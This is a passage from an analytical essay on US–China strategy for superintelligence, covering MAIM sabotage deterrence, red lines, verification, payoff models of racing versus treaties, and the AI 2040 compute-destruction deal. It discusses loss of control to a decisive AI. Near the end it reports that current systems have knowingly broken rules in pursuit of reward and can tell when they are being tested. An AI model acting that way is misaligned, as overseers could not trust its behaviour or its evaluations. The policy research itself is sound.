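*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium. Some proposals would have countries stop when a test shows that a model has a hazardous ability, such as advanced hacking. The paper argues that militaries want those abilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Yet its own proposal, MAIM, would amount to a moratorium on recursion, with sabotage as the penalty. Its objection is to a ban that nobody can enforce, so its position is closer than it first appears to that of Katzke and Futerman, who want a verified agreement not to build superintelligence.

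Hendrycks and Khoja explain how threats could lead to such an agreement. At first, each state relies on its own spies and cyberattacks, which require no treaty. Because spies make mistakes, builders have a reason to accept inspection, and the threat of sabotage gives rivals leverage to demand it. Inspectors then provide better evidence than spies could, which lets governments enforce more precise limits. In time, deterrence could rest on inspections as well as espionage and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a halt before they had a way to detect and stop violations.

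In the closing lines of the strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues write that they expect AI to make countries richer and give their leaders more to gain from trade, which could ease tensions. States could then attempt a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. Elsewhere they insist that any recursion should take place only under controlled conditions, without the pressure of a race.

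This short passage addresses both sides of the original dilemma. Going slowly and accepting little risk would reduce the danger of losing control, while joint supervision and shared benefits would reduce the danger that one state dominates the rest. No other part of the strategy deals with both dangers, so how the arrangement would work matters a great deal.

| Part of the arrangement | What Hendrycks and colleagues specify | What they leave open |
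|---|---|---|
| Trigger for sabotage | An intelligence recursion or another bid for a strategic monopoly | How much human involvement makes research acceptable |
| Choice of response | A ladder from espionage to physical attack | Which violation justifies which step |
| Decision to act | Each rival judges for itself | Whether it must consult anyone first |
| Inspection | Mutual transparency, perhaps with AI inspectors | Who runs it, and what happens if a state refuses |
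| Start of a joint recursion | Economic growth and eased tensions | How states would agree that the time had come |
| Supervision | Multilateral, slow and cautious | Members, votes, location and the power to stop |
| Benefits | States negotiate how to share them | Who receives what, and who enforces it |

The strategy's chart of policy choices places agencies like the International Atomic Energy Agency and its counterpart for chemical weapons in the middle of the range, and the Baruch Plan at the end with the most control. Hendrycks and colleagues don't adapt any of these institutional models to a joint recursion. An agency that inspects national projects would be very different from an authority that runs the only project, as the 1946 disputes over the Baruch Plan showed.

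They give no limit for acceptable risk either, though they provide a historical comparison. Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the Manhattan Project, was willing to stop it if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above about three in a million. Physicists could calculate that danger from known reactions, but nobody has a comparable method for a recursion. States that agreed on Compton's number could therefore still disagree about whether a project met it, and the decision would depend on who had a vote.

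The logic of MAIM suggests that any state able to disable the project would have to accept it, or the project would remain in danger. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would therefore be unsafe. This basis for membership, very different from that of Intelsat or Aschenbrenner's coalition, favors states with strong cyber forces and missiles. Most allies would have much less leverage, although Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that even allies would have reason to fear a recursion they did not control.

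The arrangement would also have to hold after a superintelligence was built. Before a recursion, each major power can still punish the others for cheating, which makes their promises more credible than the ones Aschenbrenner would have the United States make after it had won. But a state with physical control of a superintelligence could cheat without being punished. If the machines were in Nevada, China would need assurance that American troops could not seize them. Dividing the machines among several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for uranium plants, might help. Joint off-switches might also help, if a state could not use the superintelligence to disable them.

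## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

The supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for could begin only if the threat of sabotage first kept states from building superintelligence alone. For the threat to deter them, rivals must be able to see what a project is doing, and both sides must know which activities would provoke sabotage. Sabotage must also delay the project long enough to matter, and rivals must prefer it to waiting.

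*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting work on superintelligence, has a longer list of seven conditions. Two concern the builder, which must expect to lose more from the threat than it would gain by going ahead, and must care about such losses.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a government is watching a rival's AI project. Let *p* be the chance that the project would subjugate it, *q* the chance that sabotage would stop the project, *L* the loss from being subjugated, and *S* the cost of striking, including any retaliation. The government strikes when

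*p* × *q* × *L* > *S*.

With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *S* = 10, the government's expected gain is 15, which is more than *S*, so it strikes. If the builder disperses its machines and *q* falls to 0.2, the expected gain drops to 6 and the government holds back. With the other values unchanged, any *q* below one third prevents a strike, so the builder doesn't need to make its project invulnerable.

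Hiding or hardening a program therefore weakens deterrence, because the builder can also calculate that a strike would not be worthwhile, and then it has no reason to stop. But hiding can also raise *p*, since a government that discovers a secret bunker may conclude that the owner wants to dominate it. If *p* rises to 0.6 while *q* stays at 0.2, the expected gain is 12 and the government strikes.

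Sabotage has to be much more reliable to deter a project than to be worth trying. Suppose the builder values success at 100, would lose 20 if sabotage stopped the project, and is certain that the rival will strike. Starting the project still benefits the builder on average unless *q*, the chance that sabotage works, is above five sixths. The rival gains from attacking once *q* is above one third, so between those two values the builder goes ahead and the rival attacks.

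### Seeing the project

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that governments could observe a rival's progress well enough. Their spies would mainly watch chips, computing power and data centers, and could miss advances that come from better algorithms or more efficient learning from data. DeepSeek's reasoning model surprised senior US officials for this reason.

Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and respond too late. If each government fears being too late and knows its rival has the same fear, each has a reason to strike first. Better spying would help, but spies could also steal the technology, so a government that caught them could not be sure they had come only to monitor its work.

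Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would reduce the danger. This is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the problem. It does less to show that MAIM would work, because deterrence depends on states being able to detect a rival's recursion.

Algorithmic progress is making detection harder. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Training it may have cost about $43,000 originally, but training an equivalent model now costs about $73. As algorithms improve, existing data centers can run increasingly capable models, so a project could become far more dangerous without any new construction that satellites could photograph.

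Large data centers are still the right places to watch. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that these data centers hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress. A better algorithm would usually help the data centers' owners most, because they could run it on the most chips. However, knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are being used for.

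### Agreeing on a red line

MIRI objects that a red line at the intelligence recursion is about as late as a red line could be. Companies already want AI that writes software by itself, and the same skill is useful for AI research. A company could therefore approach the line while building an ordinary product. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance how close a company was to the line.

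The builder could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney raise this "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If AI does 80% of a laboratory's research this year, 85% next year and 90% the year after, no single step is an obvious reason to risk a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested the threshold. If the recursion line proved too late, inspections could help governments enforce an earlier one.

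The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because a power grid failure is obvious, while a laboratory can move from mostly to fully automated research without any visible event.

MIRI would move the line back to advanced chip production or to the concentration of chips in data centers. Governments could monitor both much more easily and would have years to respond. But an earlier line would mean losing or delaying many benefits of advanced AI, which the original strategy tries to keep. It would also require a state to threaten to attack a factory or data center before anyone had used it for something dangerous.

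MIRI also finds the original strategy circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which MIRI compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual move from espionage to inspection. This could work against a project large enough for spies to find, but it would give the builder another reason to hide its next project.

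### Delaying it long enough

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that sabotage would be effective enough to deter. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

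Covert attacks may cause only short delays. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developer can resume from an earlier copy of the model. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread among several owners and differ in design, so one attack would be unlikely to destroy most of them before somebody turned off the power.

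MIRI also cites two tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged and slowed each other's projects, but the essay's author had yet to see an attack stop AI development. This is weak evidence because the outcomes depend on what the designers and players believe sabotage can do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are unusually vulnerable to sabotage, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A builder could fix some of its weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

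Rehman and his co-authors also argued that sabotage might be too weak a punishment. A state would lose its program whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was successfully attacked, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would be useful even if the state kept building, because it would push the state toward less risky methods and make it spend money on defense. If the state refused to talk and kept hardening its project, rivals would know that it was hostile.

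This is a much more modest claim than deterrence. A rival that slows a project by a year has risked war only to postpone its own defeat, unless it can use the year to catch up, improve its defenses or negotiate.

### What the builder might do in return

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the builder could deter the saboteur. The 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to consider that possibility before disabling an American AI project. If a strike in the worked example carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, which the rival counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from striking would rise from 10 to 20 and exceed the expected gain of 15. The rival would then hold back even though its sabotage had a 50% chance of success.

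Governments have sabotaged weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied attacks on the German nuclear program in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But none of the targeted countries could have retaliated on the scale that China or the United States could today.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on retaliation because it is a form of preemption. The saboteur indeed does not need to retaliate, but they overlook the danger that the builder will. Their own example of the American generals weakens their argument, because if vague nuclear threats have kept other countries from attacking the US power grid, the same threats might protect American data centers.

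Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply on whether sabotage is legitimate. They answer Rehman and colleagues, who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. They expect governments to accept sabotage as self-defense once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms could change, but two governments might not change their minds at the same time. If China came to regard sabotage as self-defense while the United States still regarded it as an act of war, a limited attack could lead to a much larger conflict.

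Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment at 70%. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will set American AI development back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. Delaney also thinks that attacks would be easier to imagine if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

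### Making sabotage fail on purpose

RAND researchers have since proposed making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and he wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own. He argues that the Cold War peace held because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first.

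Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open however the technology develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

In the worked example, both proposals would lower *q* for every country, leaving rivals with little reason to attack. They would also remove the threat meant to deter a builder from starting a recursion. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, without giving anyone a sudden chance to dominate. If he is wrong, the losing side could discover the danger too late to act.

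Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily defended race would cause panic. *Against racing to AGI* adds that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible, which might leave missile strikes as a frightened government's only option.

### Destroying computing power by agreement

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) makes mutual vulnerability part of a negotiated deal. In its scenario, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and then accept "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could destroy the other's new data centers if the deal broke down.

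Kokotajlo, a co-author, describes two ways to arrange this. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Or the United States could put its new data centers in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, while China put its own in a country within America's reach, such as Canada. If either country moved to seize the other's machines, the operators would presumably destroy them first. He recommends using both methods.

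He wants destruction to be very expensive but to kill almost no one. A missile attack on data centers in Virginia could start a world war, whereas a country that stopped sending codes would cause economic damage without killing anyone directly. He intends the high cost to keep governments from using the mechanism in a dispute over tariffs.

| | Standoff without a deal | Deal in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
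| What rivals know | What their spies find, plus anything the builder discloses | Location and use of declared data centers |
| Means of attack | Sabotage, cyberattacks or missiles | Withholding codes, or seizing data centers abroad |
| Builder's best defense | Hiding and hardening | None, if it keeps its side of the deal |
| Attacker's main cost | Retaliation of unknown size | Loss of its own new data centers |

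In the worked example, a deal of this kind would raise *q* by consent and make the attacker's losses more predictable. Suppose destruction works 90% of the time and the attacker loses 40, because it loses its own machines too. A government that puts the chance of subjugation at 0.3 expects to gain 27 from striking, which is less than it would lose, so it does nothing. At 0.5 it expects to gain 45, so it strikes. Governments would therefore use the mechanism against serious threats and handle smaller disputes through diplomacy.

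The deal also creates a danger, which Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The countries would pause improvements in AI software but keep building data centers, so they would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the scenario's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added computing power could take two weeks, and if it failed in 2040, the explosion might take less than a day.

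Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed a violator's data centers would risk losing its own, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter punishing a violation. The country might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the violator from rebuilding, and by then that could mean destroying most of the physical economy of both countries. He suggests that reliable AI systems could make the decision automatically, but a false alarm would then be far more dangerous.

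Kokotajlo agrees that a government might refuse to act, but replies that governments would probably hesitate only if they thought the danger was fairly low, and that they would have had several years to study it by then. His greatest concern about the plan is that their judgment could still be wrong. Davidson would prefer to freeze the number of chips at first and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo considers that a reasonable alternative but points out that countries can destroy a data center but cannot easily get rid of an algorithm once people know it.

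The scenario also provides no agreed way to settle a dispute before anyone uses the codes. A July 2026 critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the two presidents would simply bargain and threaten each other over each new AI technique. Radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether a new training method is dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited better proposals.

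### Agreement, secrecy or war

Without a deal, the threat of sabotage seems most likely to produce secrecy, because a government can start hiding and defending its machines on its own, while inspections require its rival's cooperation. Today's data centers are so large that hiding them is slow and expensive, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that there is a period in which both sides might prefer to talk. But a rival can also use that period to attack. In the worked example, the rival expects to gain 15 by striking before the builder disperses its machines and only 6 by striking afterward, so the start of construction could set off a strike.

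In 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed afraid enough for the threat of sabotage to give it much reason to hide its AI work or negotiate. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they can stay ahead. According to most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

If the two countries' fear grows, its effect will depend largely on whether they can already check what the other is doing. Delaney argues that both would then have a reason to develop reliable verification, but each would be tempted to break out first until they had it. Fear could therefore speed up an agreement that was already within reach. If inspectors had no access and no tested methods, fear would be more likely to drive projects into hiding and tempt rivals to attack before those projects succeeded.

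## Whether agreement has to come before the program

The United States could seek an agreement with China before starting a crash program, or start the program and negotiate later. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the agreement should come first, and that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing has especially good reason to want one. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts from nearly the same beliefs but concludes that the program should come first. They disagree mainly about how much a state would gain by racing while its rival held back.

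### Three dangers of a race

Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from advocates of a race: that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman defend neither assumption, but try to show that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene in time.

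The first danger is war, begun by sabotage or open attack, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman find three ways to avoid this, and each undercuts the case for racing. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but they doubt that anything so large could stay secret. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Good security does not help much either, because it gives China more reason to attack, while weak security lets Chinese spies steal the results and keep pace cheaply.

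The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military could also defeat its own developer. It would have to outclass rivals' best AI too, which implies very rapid progress, and safety methods could then stop working before anyone had time to replace them.

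The third danger is a coup in the United States after an American victory. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, which would make seizing power much easier. Racing increases this danger because the project would move quickly and in secret, without public input.

A state has to survive all three dangers to benefit from winning. If it had a 70% chance of surviving each one, for example, its chance of surviving all three would be about 34%.

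### Which premises matter most

Most of Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the assumption of a decisive advantage. Without it, a rival has less reason to go to war, and an AI that escapes is less able to overpower everyone. But the United States also has less reason to race, so an advocate of the program cannot easily answer them by dropping the assumption.

However, even if a race would be terrible for both states, each might still want to race alone. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore also requires racing alone to be worse for a state than mutual restraint. A state racing alone would still face some of the danger, since AI could improve suddenly and its owners could seize power at home. But without a competitor, the state could stop whenever its safety tests looked bad, which would remove much of the pressure that makes loss of control likely. Katzke and Futerman also treat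 each state as a single actor, so their argument misses leaders whose interests differ from their country's, such as a president who might see greater personal power as a benefit.

Even cautious governments could end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build superintelligence. China could reason the same way, even if both governments would prefer that nobody built it. To hold back, each would need more confidence that the other would do the same.

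### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 for each | US 0, China 3 |
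| United States races | US 3, China 0 | 1 for each |

Let *r* be the chance that China holds back. The United States gets an average payoff of 4*r* if it holds back and 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*, if it races. Holding back is therefore better when *r* is above 50%. At 60%, holding back gives 2.4 and racing gives 2.2.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing gives 1 + 4*r*, which is always one more than holding back gives. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

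Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above one in nine. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and that enforcement might hardly be necessary. But setting the payoff for racing alone so far below the payoff for mutual restraint already assumes that racing alone is a bad idea, which an advocate of racing would dispute.

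Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, divide the dispute into smaller questions. In their model, two countries develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. *A* is the value of getting AGI first, and *B* the value of coming second. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of winning. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c*. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

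(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. Any expected harm above 24 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Two governments could agree about the harm and still choose differently because one thinks speed matters more. The model assumes that one country accelerating alone causes as much harm as both accelerating. If a country accelerating alone could be more careful, a prisoner's dilemma would be more likely.

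Fear of a rival is not enough to produce cooperation in these models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. They sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. New "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing dangers that threaten everyone, such as misuse and misalignment.

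### How much winning is worth

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether the leading state would gain a decisive advantage. They suggest domination may depend on the size of the lead. If AI advances through 30 levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing model weights or training on a better model's outputs. Military strength may also depend more on the number of drones and other weapons than on having the best AI.

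Delaney adds that nuclear deterrence may be hard to defeat even with superintelligence. A government can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave enough for retaliation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument in four payoff tables. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter, but the numbers also imply how much trust each table requires.

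| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Doubt that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never (equal if the rival is certain to hold back) |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Rival more than one-third likely to hold back |

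The doubts about domination are therefore not enough to make holding back attractive. In the third table, racing is still the safer choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. Holding back becomes attractive only in the last step, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperation, such as a lower risk of war. They do not estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is.

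They could have made a stronger case by also subtracting the risk of catastrophe from the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were one point lower in the third table, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back too. Whether that deduction is justified depends on how much of the danger comes from haste and how much from the technology itself.

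### When a state would pause out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a selfish government would accept a moratorium. Dung is also a co-author, and two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In their model, two states choose once between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose *C*, which can be much greater than 1.

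Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the stronger state is very likely to win, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to two thresholds. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least 5.18 × *W* × *P* − 1. It pauses even while the rival races if *C* is at least 19.73 × *W* × *P* − 1.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, *W* is 1 and *P* is 0.5, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If both governments think losing control is as bad as winning is good, they race. If they think it is five times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If they think it is ten times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does.

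Both thresholds fall when losing is less bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. The thresholds also fall when the result depends more on luck, because a state that races is then less sure of winning.

A large lead makes agreement harder in one respect. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader pauses even against a racing rival once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the laggard will not join a pause until *C* reaches about 3.6. If both states put *C* at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This is a problem for a plan to build a lead and then ask China to stop. The offer would also have to make losing less bad for China, as Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference is meant to do, and China would have to believe the offer despite the commitment problem.

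The model's "moratorium" is also less demanding than a real one. One of the two states still wins when both pause, and the pause makes the winner's superintelligence perfectly safe. An agreement banning superintelligence would take that win away from the leader, so the United States would probably be harder to persuade than the formulas imply, and China easier to persuade.

Roussel and colleagues think *C* is rising, at least in people's minds. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley summit, and the AI safety institutes that governments then founded. They also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The model depends on how leaders value the danger, but much of this evidence is about researchers and voters. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the Trump administration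 had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

### Aschenbrenner's case against arms control

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. They would be tempted to break any agreement, and would expect their rivals to be tempted too.

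Aschenbrenner thinks a small breach of an AI treaty could bring a decisive lead, and he supports this by comparing two kinds of nuclear disarmament. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who secretly built another hundred would have gained little. If both had given up all their warheads, a secret hundred could have been decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case.

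This objection is serious, but its strength depends on the value of cheating and the chance of getting caught. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 5. Suppose the rival is complying, and let *d* be the chance that it discovers a breach in time to start its own program. The cheater receives 1 if caught in time and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4*d*. Complying is worth 4, so cheating is worse than complying if *d* is above 25%. If racing alone brings domination worth 20, *d* has to exceed 84%. Aschenbrenner is right that a treaty would be fragile if the prize were that large and a secret program needed only a few months.

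But the cheater would also have to control what it built while working alone, in secret and in a hurry. If losing control counts as 0 and the cheater has only a one-in-five chance of keeping control, a prize of 20 has an expected value of 4, which is no more than the value of complying.

Aschenbrenner's comparison also suggests a more stable treaty design. Like the arms reductions of the 1980s, the treaty could leave both sides with substantial capabilities, in this case advanced models and large data centers. A cheater would then start with little or no lead, and its rival could respond quickly. The disadvantage, which Davidson identified in the *AI 2040* deal, is that more computing power makes an intelligence explosion faster if the agreement fails.

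The measured US lead is far shorter than the two years he wants, so the United States would be choosing between a fragile treaty and a close race. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. The plan also requires the American government to want a safety regime once it has won.

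Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over work that looked harmless. This weakens the case for the first of the three dangers, but it also makes an early agreement less likely, since governments that do not believe in superintelligence have little reason to negotiate about it.

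Believing that AGI would give the first mover an advantage might not make governments cautious. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who held this belief favored a more aggressive US response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual processes. Exercises are weak evidence of what real officials would do, but these participants did not show the restraint that Katzke and Futerman expect of rational states.

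### Whether a program gives leverage

Supporters of starting before an agreement can also argue that China will not negotiate seriously until it faces an American program. Without one, the United States would have nothing to trade away, and a working program could convince skeptical officials that the danger is real.

The best historical support is the 1987 missile treaty. In December 1979, NATO decided to place new American missiles in Europe and at the same time offered to negotiate limits. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles began to arrive in November 1983. They returned in 1985, and the treaty eliminated those missiles along with their Soviet counterparts. The deployment probably helped produce a better agreement than an appeal for restraint would have.

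But NATO made its offer four years before the missiles arrived. A comparable American policy would offer China limits on superintelligence now and threaten a crash program if it refused. In the 1980s, neither side was about to gain permanent dominance, and both could destroy their missiles in front of inspectors. A government cannot as easily give up what its researchers have learned about building superintelligence.

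An unconditional program could also make China less willing to hold back. In the first payoff table, a Chinese government that thinks the United States is 60% likely to show restraint will hold back too. If a crash program lowers that estimate to 40%, China will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. A conditional threat avoids the problem if China believes that the United States will race if China races and hold back if China holds back.

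The United States already has much of the leverage that a program would provide. American companies have the leading models, and Washington restricts China's access to the best chips. Washington could offer to limit the companies or relax the chip restrictions without starting a state project. A crash program would increase the threat to China, but it would also give China a clearer reason to start its own program.

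### What evidence would favor each order

The best time to negotiate depends partly on what countries give up through restraint in the meantime. In another version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn something from AI until it does. Suppose a country that accelerates alone would gain a net 10 when AGI arrives, but restraint earns it 1 more in each earlier round. Restraint holds only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 9%, so the countries should agree early.

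The result reverses if faster development gains 1 more per round but brings a net loss of 10 when AGI arrives. Restraint is then the better choice only once the chance of arrival exceeds about 9%. Today's AI boom looks more like this case, because companies earn a great deal by moving quickly. Governments might therefore not accept limits until the danger is close, which is a reason to prepare an agreement in advance.

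Researchers also disagree about which period is most dangerous. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, covers fears of both a rapid race and a long, ambiguous period before AGI. If uncertainty about who is ahead is the greater danger, an agreement that prolonged it could do harm, and faster development would look better.

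Proof of a secret Chinese state program would strengthen the case for starting an American one, because it would make it less likely that China was holding back. The public evidence still suggests that no such program exists, and Rendall and colleagues also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, but that is a company's plan rather than a state program.

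Evidence about AI safety would be even more useful. If safety methods developed for one generation of AI reliably worked on much stronger generations, a country racing alone could expect to keep control of its systems. Racing alone might then be worth more than mutual restraint, which would strengthen the case for starting the program before seeking an agreement. If the methods often failed, winning the race would be worth less to everyone, including a country that cheated on an agreement. Rendall and colleagues report that current systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward and can often tell when someone is testing them. Both findings favor seeking an agreement first.

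Trying for an agreement first is also easier to reverse than starting the program first. The United States could make China a conditional offer while American companies continued their work. If China refused, the United States could still start a program and would have lost little time. If it started the program first and China responded with its own, both governments would have to stop projects they had already paid for to reverse course, when each had more reason to fear the other.

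## Verifying an agreement between the United States and China

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. Apart from the chip monitoring that Harris and Harris suggest, the crash-program proposals offer few ways to provide it. Hendrycks and colleagues call for transparency but do not settle who would inspect. The most detailed verification designs come from people who want to slow AI development.

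### What inspectors would check

Chips are the natural place to start verification, because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies on this. Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Finding the ones already sold is harder and would take sales records, electricity data, informants and spies. Some plans skip these older chips, which will soon be a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues object that a hidden stock large enough to train a dangerous model remains large enough no matter how many chips others buy.

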